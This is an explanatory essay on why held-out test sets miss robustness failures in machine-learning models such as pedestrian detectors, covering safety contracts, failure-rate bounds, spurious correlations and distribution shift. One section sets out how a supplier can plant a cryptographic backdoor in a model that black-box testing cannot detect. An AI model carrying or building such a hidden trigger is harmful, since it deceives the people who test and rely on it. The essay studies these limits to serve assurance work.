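# Why test data misses robustness failures unrelated to a model's operating environment

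## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A pedestrian detector takes an image from a car's camera and returns a box around each person in it. Engineers train a neural network to do this on street photographs with the boxes already drawn, then test it on photographs they kept out of training. A detector can score well on this test and still miss a person in plain view when the image changes in a way that doesn't affect the right answer, such as the addition of a faint pattern of pixel noise or a change in the brickwork behind the person.

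Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), from Bosch and the University of York, argued in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that testing on held-out data is a poor way to find failures like this. They asked what evidence would justify putting such a detector in a self-driving car, and concluded that a test result needs strong support from other evidence.

The example from here on is an invented pedestrian detector, loosely modelled on the one in their case study. It works on city streets by day, with one forward-facing camera, and finds 98 of every 100 pedestrians in its test photographs.

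### The basic terms

A model is a rule that a learning algorithm has built from examples to turn inputs into outputs. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the rule no longer changes once training stops, so the same input always produces the same output. If the example detector misses a woman in one image, it will miss her every time it receives that image. Any randomness in its failures comes from which images it receives.

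A feature is any property of an input that the output can depend on, whether or not a person would notice it. A pedestrian's outline is a feature, and so is a slight tint that the lens leaves on the whole picture. The definition has to be this broad because the network receives only a grid of numbers. No number in the grid stands for *pedestrian*, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of the pixel values. The grid also doesn't mark which numbers carry information about people and which about the camera. An irrelevant feature is one that should not change the correct output in the operating environment.

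The operating environment consists of the scenes in which the model has to work, the sensors, and the rest of the system around the model. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of that environment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines an ODD by such things as environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and by the traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The British standards body BSI (2023) distinguishes the ODD from the conditions a vehicle actually meets once deployed, since some of those may fall outside it. An ODD in this style has entries for rain and night, but probably not for the texture of walls.

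The test set consists of labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use to estimate how often the model is right. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, testing data is meant to provide an independent evaluation that confirms expected performance. The word "independent" can mislead, because test photographs often come from the same cars and cities as the training photographs, even though the two sets are separate.

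A robustness deficit is a trained model's tendency to give a wrong output when an input changes in a way that should not matter. To look for one, engineers apply a perturbation, a defined and usually small change to the input, and see whether the output changes. A wrong output does not necessarily cause an accident. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) used perturbations from a set of 72 for camera and laser-scanner data, first on recorded data and later on a full-size car in an urban street. Some that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while others that badly disturbed the model's outputs had little visible effect on the driving. The systems tested were a steering model and a laser-based driving stack, not a camera-based pedestrian detector, but for such a detector too, the size of a deficit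 in the model is a weak guide to the harm it does in the vehicle.

The last term, "assurance case", means a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes the word "auditable", which matters because someone other than the manufacturer has to be able to follow the reasoning. Regulators increasingly expect such arguments. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and that the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

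When Burton and colleagues wrote, no safety standard set out accepted methods for evaluating a machine-learning model. A specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, now exists, but according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), it sets safety objectives and leaves open how to verify them. A good benchmark score is not enough to verify them. Gauerhof (2024) observes in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, and that a function with a lower average score may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

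### The safety contract

"Meeting the requirements" needs a precise definition. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image in advance, so pedestrian detection can't use the simplest definition, that the model's output is correct for every possible input. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to check, as *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains. Someone has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance at which the detector must find one, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

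So Burton and colleagues use a weaker condition, the safety contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

In words, the claim is that for every input i in the set I of possible inputs, if i meets the assumptions A, then the model's output M(i) meets the guarantees G for that input.

For the example detector, A might be that it is daytime in a city street, that the image comes from the camera fitted to the car, and that any pedestrian who matters is within 40 metres and at most half hidden. G might be that the detector draws a box around every such pedestrian, with edges within ten pixels of the true ones. The requirements in the 2019 case study are similar but use letters in place of numbers. They describe pedestrians X pixels wide and Y pixels high with C% of the body hidden, and they set limits on false alarms and misses per frame and on how far a box may stray vertically and horizontally.

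Because of the "if", the contract still holds when an input breaks an assumption, whatever the model does. The example detector could miss every pedestrian at night without breaching the contract. The rest of the system then has to keep the car off the road at night, and the assurance case has to show that it does.

Irrelevant features matter because of the words "for every" in the contract. Wall texture appears in neither A nor G, so the contract covers daytime images with every kind of wall, including kinds missing from the collected images. An engineer who worries about an irrelevant feature can leave it out of A, in which case the model has to handle any value the feature takes. Or she can restrict the feature in A, which is hard to do for walls but possible for, say, the camera and its compression setting. Someone then has to make sure that the vehicle keeps to the restriction.

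No one can check the contract on every input. Burton says so directly, and describes the usual way out, which is to infer from limited evidence that the contract holds often enough. In the 2019 paper this becomes a conditional probability:

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > required level

The relaxed contract requires that, among inputs that meet the assumptions, the share whose outputs meet the guarantees exceed some target. If an irrelevant feature makes the model fail on a single image, that failure breaches the strict contract, whereas under the relaxed contract it counts in proportion to how often such images occur.

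### The claim, and the causes of failure it concerns

Burton and colleagues write that a key weakness of testing a model on data kept back from training is its "apparent inability to detect robustness deficits" when those deficits involve feature dimensions that have no direct bearing on the environment in which the model will operate. A feature dimension is a way in which inputs can vary, such as brightness or the height of a person. The claim is that a model can go wrong because of some property of the image that is unrelated to the conditions it was built for, and that a test on kept-back data seems unable to reveal this.

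The word "apparent" qualifies "inability", which would make the claim false if taken literally. An engineer who suspects the brickwork is causing a problem can photograph people in front of fifty different walls, label the pictures and add them to the test set, which can then detect the problem. The claim makes sense for the test sets people normally build, which aim to resemble the operating environment along the dimensions somebody thought to list. Such a set covers other dimensions only by accident, if at all.

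Burton and colleagues name robustness deficits as one of three causes of poor performance. They illustrate them with adversarial perturbations, which are inputs that look to a person much like other inputs but that the model puts in a completely different category with high confidence. They describe the difficulty as getting the model to respond to the properties that matter for its task and not to irrelevant ones.

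Another cause is distributional shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the system later meets. Dangerous situations may be too rare for the data to include many of them, or the world may change after training. In *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of detectors that look for people from the air in search and rescue, three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people present that a detector finds) under rain but all of it under low light. An ordinary test set can expose this failure, because darkness is an obvious condition to include in an ODD and engineers know how to take pictures at night.

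The paper's remaining cause is a difference between the training and execution platforms. Before an image reaches the network, it passes through a lens, some image filters and a buffer. If these differ between the data-collection car and the production car, the model may have learned to depend on hidden features of the first that are absent from the second. Burton and colleagues list this separately from robustness deficits, and their claim could be read strictly as excluding it. But the two categories are hard to separate. The traces a camera leaves in an image have no bearing on where the people are, so a detector that depends on them also fits the description of a robustness deficit.

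### Three things an "irrelevant feature" can be

The phrase covers at least three different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

It can mean a pixel-level pattern that describes nothing in the scene. Suppose the example detector puts a box around a woman at the kerb. Someone then calculates a change to each pixel, too small to see, that makes the box disappear. No object, surface or light in the street corresponds to the change. Burton and colleagues discuss this case most, and they note that sensor noise, as well as deliberate manipulation, can produce disturbances that mislead a network.

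It can also mean real scene content that does not bear on the task. The wall behind the woman is really there, but she is a pedestrian whatever it looks like. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured how much such content affects five object detectors. They took everyday photographs that contained a single object and replaced the background with another natural scene with nothing to detect. Missed detections rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. Average precision, the usual summary score, changed much less. One detector kept about 93% of its score while its misses rose by 159%. Pasting an object into a new scene could itself confuse a detector, but the same suppression of detections also appeared in unaltered photographs.

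Researchers disagree about whether to call an image's background "irrelevant". Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe spurious correlations as features that predict the label in the training data without any causal link to it, with backgrounds as their main example. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) objects that this dismisses a real aid to recognition. The objection is partly fair, because a blurred upright shape is more likely to be a person on a pavement than on a rooftop. But the definition used here concerns the correct output, and a clearly visible person on a rooftop is still a person. Context may help a model reach the right answer, but the deficit appears when an unusual context is enough to make the model miss someone it should find.

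Finally, it can mean a source artefact, a feature left in the data by the place, device or processing that produced it. Suppose the example detector's photographs came from a car whose image processor sharpened edges and left a thin bright halo around people. The network learns to use the halo. The test photographs came from the same car, so they have the halo too, and the detector finds 98 in 100 people. If the manufacturer then fits a camera that doesn't produce the halo, the detector can miss more people even though the street is the same and no one has tampered with the pixels.

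Burton's later paper treats some of these problems separately as well. Its sample analysis of a pedestrian detector links missed pedestrians to a lack of robustness to minor input changes, and proposes adversarial training as a remedy. It lists spurious correlations in the training data separately, as a cause of false alarms. The background experiments complicate that second entry. Zlotnikov and colleagues found fewer false alarms but more misses, probably because they had removed a helpful background. If a background that the model associates with pedestrians appeared in an image without one, it might well produce the false alarms Burton describes.

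### What the 2019 paper offers in support

Burton and colleagues reach their claim by analysis. They ask what a test set would have to do to count as adequate evidence, and find that it falls short in several ways, including in its ability to uncover robustness problems. To show that such problems exist, they cite earlier work on adversarial examples, which found that networks with good accuracy can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person.

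Burton and colleagues report no experiment that tests the claim. Their one experiment examines how a network's internal activity responds when the lower half of a pedestrian is covered, and their own requirements list such occlusion as a normal part of the operating environment. A direct test would need a model known to depend on some irrelevant feature, and a test set built in the usual way by someone unaware of that dependence. The result would support the claim if the test score gave no sign of the problem but deliberately changing the feature produced failures. The background study comes fairly close to this, since its five detectors started from ordinary photographs and lost many of their detections once the backgrounds changed. The weakness is also not limited to SqueezeNet, the small network that Burton and colleagues used. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*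 (2026), four more recent detectors all lost accuracy steadily as synthetic image corruption grew more severe.

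## Working out what a passed test shows

A test score is an average, and most of what it can miss depends on which inputs it includes and in what proportions.

Let fail(i) be 1 if the model breaks the guarantees in its safety contract on input i, and 0 if it meets them. Its value is fixed once training stops. The failure rate that a test estimates is then

test failure rate = Σ P_test(i) × fail(i)

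where P_test(i) is how often input i occurs in the source of the test images, and the sum runs over all inputs that meet the contract's assumptions. The rate on the road has the same formula with different weights:

field failure rate = Σ P_field(i) × fail(i)

The model affects both lines only through fail(i), which is the same in each. Apart from chance in sampling, a gap between test and field can therefore only come from the weights on fail(i). Suppose the example detector misses 1% of pedestrians on dry streets and 6% on wet ones. If a fifth of the test pedestrians are on wet streets, it misses 2% overall, the figure given earlier. In a city where 60% of pedestrians are on wet streets, the same detector misses 4%.

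Reliability engineers call the field weights the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their whole assessment on it, because the reliability of software depends on how people use it as well as on the code. Burton writes that nobody can characterise the weights perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Burton's own working formula divides the number of failures by the number of test inputs. This treats every input as equally likely, so the test inputs need to mirror the expected distribution. An engineer can try to match that distribution for the conditions listed in the ODD, but sensor noise is probably not among them.

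### What a test with no failures can bound

A clean test doesn't establish a failure rate of zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose the detector fails on a share p of inputs. One randomly drawn input succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independently drawn inputs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, find the p at which that probability is only 5%:

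(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 images without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the detector's failure rate is 0.03%. This means a detector with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one in twenty chance of passing all 10,000. The 95% is not the probability that this particular detector's failure rate is below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of images. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million images without a failure.

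Besides a large n, the derivation requires that the test images come from the same distribution as the images on the road. Otherwise, p means different things in the two places. The images also have to be independent. If the 10,000 images are frames from 100 drives, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole drive at once, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The images also can't have been used to build or choose the detector. If a team tests twenty detectors that each fail 0.03% of the time, on average one will pass without a failure by luck, and a team that picks the best scorer will pick that one. Finally, the labels have to be right, because a pedestrian whom both the labeller and the detector overlook doesn't count as a failure.

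Careful engineers can ensure independence, untouched test images and good labels. Matching the distribution is harder because the match must cover every feature the model depends on, including those nobody has thought of. A robustness deficit can fail to affect the score for three reasons: the feature behind it never varies in the test data, that feature varies together with the label, or the failing inputs are too rare to appear.

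### A feature that never varies in the test data

Suppose a feature has one value throughout the test data, but a different value in a share q of the inputs on the road. Write r₀ for the failure rate on inputs with the familiar value and r₁ for the rate on the rest:

field failure rate = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

The test bounds r₀ but gives no information about r₁, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A model with no test failures could therefore still have a field failure rate as high as about 3/n + q, and adding more test images does not change q.

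Two improved versions of the example detector, A and B, both process the same 10,000 test images without a failure, so the bound is 0.03% for both. Detector B also depends on a faint noise pattern from the camera's sensor, but every test image has the same pattern, so the test results can't distinguish B from A. On the road, 2% of inputs have another pattern, perhaps because the supplier changed the sensor during production, and B fails on 40% of those. Its field failure rate is therefore at least 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%, about 27 times the bound, even if B never fails on anything else. Detector A ignores the pattern, so the bound holds for A as long as the test images match road inputs in the features that do affect it.

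Testing on 100,000 images of the same kind would lower the bound to 0.003%, but B's real failure rate would stay the same, at about 270 times that bound. Testing on just six images with the other noise pattern would produce at least one failure with 95% probability (1 − 0.6⁶). An engineer who knew nothing about sensor noise would reach the same probability with about 370 images drawn at random from cars on the road. The original 10,000 images would have been far more than enough if they had been drawn that way.

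### Equal scores from different models

Real models do come in pairs like A and B. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model) underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If these models differ in other ways, arbitrary details of training decide which one the pipeline returns.

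Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but neither number separately. A disease that spreads fast and clears up quickly can therefore fit the data as well as one that spreads slowly and lingers, yet the two forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happens to start.

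D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the network's starting weights. The researchers also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, from the same pre-trained starting point, changing only the random choices in the last stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some used copies of the ordinary test photographs, corrupted at the strongest setting. Another used ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

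| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores were more than twenty times as spread out on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images also didn't help identify the more robust copies, because their correlations with scores on corrupted images were weak and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

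The average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, while copies typically differed from one another by two or three. Underspecification explains only those differences. Most of the loss comes from a weakness that every copy shares, so training with another seed won't fix it.

A second experiment is closer to detector B. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start of the last training stage, and then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The ten scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but sampling noise would not readily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had almost identical calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on each of the four familiar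 cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

If a manufacturer retrains detector A on the same data with the same code and gets the same test score, the new model may still behave like detector B. Stress-test results apply only to the trained weights that were tested, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the stress tests after retraining.

### A feature that varies together with the label

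Suppose the test photographs with people in them come from paved shopping streets, and the ones without people from bare asphalt roads. Both surfaces are well represented, so a table of the conditions covered shows no gap, even though none of the photographs has a person on asphalt. A detector that uses paving as a sign of a person does well in both training and the test.

On the road, the detector's failure rate stays near the tested rate as long as pedestrians are usually on paving. If 5% of the pedestrians it meets are on asphalt and it misses 30% of those, they add 1.5 percentage points to its miss rate. The formula from the sensor example still applies, with q now the share of inputs in which the usual pairing is absent. But this detector's dependence comes from its training data, whereas Detector B's arose by accident and a second training run might have avoided it. Paving helps to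 predict the labels in the shopping-street data, so training pushes every model towards relying on it, and adding more photographs from the same streets strengthens that push.

D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, which they call structural. One of their examples is a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, because it reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information outside the picture. In use, the model would be given lesions that no doctor has marked yet. A model can rely on a hospital's own marker on an X-ray in the same way.

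Often the pairing is only approximate, so the test set includes a few exceptions, but they have little effect on the average score. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, a model trained in the ordinary way gets only 57.3% of its worst group right, as Kumar (2026) reports in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. Scoring each group separately exposes the problem if someone has recorded the backgrounds and the groups are large enough. With two images in a group, a model that fails half the time still has one chance in four of getting both right. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same problem with validation data, the images used to choose between versions of a model. Most of its data sets had two validation images per minority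 group. The group scores clearly overestimated how well the corrected models would do on the test data, and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings.

Paving and water are at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether patterns too faint for a person to notice can predict labels in the same way. Their definitions are for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

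E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps on ordinary images, and a tiny change can turn it against the model.

To find out whether ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each picture, they chose a class at random, made a tiny change that caused a standard network to assign the picture to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared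 with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. In a harsher variant, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test. The new networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

These networks could learn almost nothing useful from the visible content, so they must have learned mainly from the faint patterns, which also predict the labels of ordinary test photographs. Relying on these patterns therefore raises a model's test score, and a team that always picks the highest-scoring model may be selecting for that reliance. This makes the patterns a worse problem for the tester than a feature that never varies, which doesn't affect the score.

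Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. They also cite a finding that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version can come from visible features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the word "useful", arguing that a truly useful feature should also let a network learn good general-purpose representations of images. The dispute is mostly about why adversarial examples exist. A test set can also miss a blind spot that has no predictive pattern behind it, because ordinary images almost never land there.

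### Failing inputs that are too rare to turn up

If one input in 100,000 makes a detector fail, a test of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The bound of 0.03% is correct in this case, since the true rate of 0.001% is well below it. A larger test of the same kind would help, because 300,000 images would have a 95% chance of including a failing one.

A rate this low can still matter because a car's camera takes so many pictures. At ten images a second, it takes 36,000 an hour, so the detector would fail on average about once every three hours of driving. An isolated failure might do no harm, since the camera takes another image a tenth of a second later. Several failures in a row as the car approaches a crossing could be dangerous, and we can't tell from the per-image rate whether failures will be isolated or consecutive.

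Rarity also doesn't protect a model from someone who makes failing inputs on purpose. A perturbation that almost never arises by chance adds almost nothing to either average, but an attacker can produce it as often as they like. Such inputs are often very close to ones the model handles correctly, so a tester may be able to search for them.

Such a search can be provably hopeless when someone has planted the defect deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on held-out applications and is satisfied. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the decision on any application by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, which lets the company sell approvals.

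The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to produce them. The company trains an honest model and adds a signature check that uses the public key. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as those last digits, as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every real application, the honest model's output is used. If it is valid, the check overrides the model. To get a loan approved, the company signs the rest of the application with its secret key and writes the signature into the last digits.

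A tester who found an input on which the honest and the backdoored model disagree would have found a valid signature without the secret key, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. So no efficient black-box test, one that only submits inputs and looks at outputs, can tell the models apart. The theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography relies on them. The theorem also covers only efficient tests, because a tester with unlimited time could try every input.

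The result holds for any training procedure, even one that guarantees robust models. Someone could turn such a model into one where every input has a close neighbour that the model gets wrong, and black-box testing would not reveal the difference. An inspector who reads the code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. For two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. Those proofs rely on more specific assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

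This limits what testing can do against a dishonest supplier. It doesn't show that accidental deficits are hard to find, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce anything like a signature check. Six suitable images would reveal Detector B's dependence on sensor noise. But a manufacturer that doesn't trust the company supplying its detector can't make up for that with more black-box testing. It needs some control over the training, or a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such defence, which averages the model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of each input. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and heavier noise reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

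### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Even so, test scores are often a very good guide to performance on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source and on data that differed in some way, then plotted one against the other. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line when both axes were rescaled to spread out the accuracies near 0% and 100%.

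The line fit the data closely. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet, 0.990 for simulated fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region. Test scores therefore carry some information about robustness, and for many changes in the data, a team that improves its ordinary score can expect to improve its shifted score as well.

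Miller's line is less help in deciding whether a particular detector is safe. It usually runs below the diagonal, so accuracy on shifted data is predictable but lower than the test score, and nobody knows how much lower until they have collected some shifted data. The line also describes models that range from poor to excellent. D'Amour's 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have nearly the same test score, and their shifted accuracies would vary little compared with the range of the whole plot, so both findings can be true. A manufacturer choosing among several finalists with nearly equal scores is in D'Amour's situation and gets little help from Miller's line.

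Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, two of which look a lot like the sensor-noise example. In one, models had to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. The images differed mainly in how hospitals stain and photograph the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals got anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one. In the other, R² fell to 0.44 when random pixel noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, but went back up to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

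Their mathematical model suggests why. In a simplified setting with two classes, they prove that a nearly straight line appears if the direction in which the data shift is unrelated to what the models rely on. If someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models, the relation can fail to hold. A robustness deficit is harmful exactly when the data shift in a direction the model depends on.

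In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, and show that ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive relation when those conditions hold. Most of the popular benchmarks do have this relation. A good result on them is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on spurious correlations, because the shift may never have tested for this. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that data from before and after a real upheaval, such as a pandemic, would be a better test.

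Even when accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data are strongly correlated overall, the correlation can be negative within a large part of the shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the shifted data for groups of images on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was +0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of about three quarters of the images. For wildlife photographs from an unfamiliar camera location, it was +0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about a sixth, which included half-hidden animals and infrared pictures.

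A search designed to find negative correlations may find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this by choosing the subsets using some of their models and measuring the correlations on others, and the X-ray result held even when the two groups came from different families of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets made up of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The share of shifted images that showed the reversal varied a lot, and was only 6% to 8% in one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. A negative correlation means that models with higher test scores tend to score lower on the shifted subset, not that the best models fail on it. That still makes the test score a poor basis for choosing a model for those images.

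Vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. Both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models because they had no task-specific training, or equally familiar because much of the data is public.

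The kind of shift seems to matter most. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), models with similar test accuracy performed very differently on new classes of object, but test accuracy was the best available predictor of performance on noisy, pixelated or brightened images, with some exceptions. That agrees with most of Miller's results on corrupted pictures. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data. They failed when the new data consisted of subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation, which is the situation of a detector that has learned to look for paving. On subgroups without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

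## Deciding which irrelevant features need evidence

Six images with the unfamiliar noise pattern would probably reveal Detector B's failure, but only an engineer who already suspects the sensor will take them. Engineers could suspect countless features, so someone has to list candidates, shorten the list to what the team can investigate, and record the reason for each removal.

### Drawing up the list

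A convenient order for considering irrelevant features starts with the scene and follows the image through the sensor and the processing chain. The circumstances in which people collected the training data come next, and possible deliberate interference comes last.

For the pedestrian detector, the scene includes walls, road surfaces, shadows, posters that show people, and clothing. Common sense is a poor guide to which of these affect detection. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. In some trials the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a person. Two of the cars never slowed down when it wore the strips, however bright the street lighting, although both slowed in some trials when it wore only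 black. The third car stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips.

The effect depends on the car and the light. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports tests of four cars with a mannequin in ordinary clothes and in full high-visibility work clothing. At night, a Honda Accord avoided the mannequin in two of five runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in none when it wore the work clothes. With the work clothes, a Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run in five to three. In daylight, no car did worse with the work clothes. Five runs are too few to say much about one car. Both studies also tested complete braking systems rather than a camera's network alone, but their results are still reason enough to put clothing on the list of features that need evidence.

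The sensor contributes its noise pattern, dirt on the lens, and ageing. Besides parameters for the environment and the aircraft's own motion, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes "system health" parameters, which record whether the system has to cope with wear and failed sensors. These can help identify features that come from the sensor.

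For the processing chain, an engineer can write down every step between the sensor and the network, with its version and settings, for both the car that collected the data and the production car. Any difference goes on the list. This includes differences in compression, resizing and colour correction, as well as in lenses, filters and buffers. Units can also differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit.

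Data collection adds irrelevant features from the cities, seasons, routes and cars that happened to supply the photographs. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, and the workaround can add another such feature. If a team stages its pictures of children running into the road on a closed test track, the track's appearance will be correlated with the presence of children in the data.

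For deliberate manipulation, the entries depend on what a person could tamper with. Anyone can put a sticker on a wall or wear a patterned shirt, but changing individual pixels requires access to the camera feed.

### Cutting it

The team can decide what to do with each entry by asking whether the feature can vary in operation, whether it could have been correlated with the label in the training data, and how serious a failure would be.

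The team can drop a feature if something keeps it fixed in operation, and whatever keeps it fixed then belongs among the assumptions of the safety contract. Features that varied with the label in training, as the paving did, get higher priority, but a feature that didn't vary with the label can still matter, like Detector B's noise pattern.

The harm an irrelevant feature does depends heavily on how long it lasts. Pai analyses a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and confirms a sign if its detector finds it in at least six of twelve images. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system will fail to confirm a sign only about 5 times in 100,000. But the same 10% could come from a processing fault that spoils all twelve images in one encounter in ten, and the system would then fail to confirm one sign in ten. Pai uses independence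 only to set the requirements, and says that engineers have to verify them on realistic images, which are not independent. When engineers cut the list, a feature that persists for a whole encounter, such as a wall or a coat, deserves more attention than one that flickers from frame to frame.

For the example detector, part of the list might look like this:

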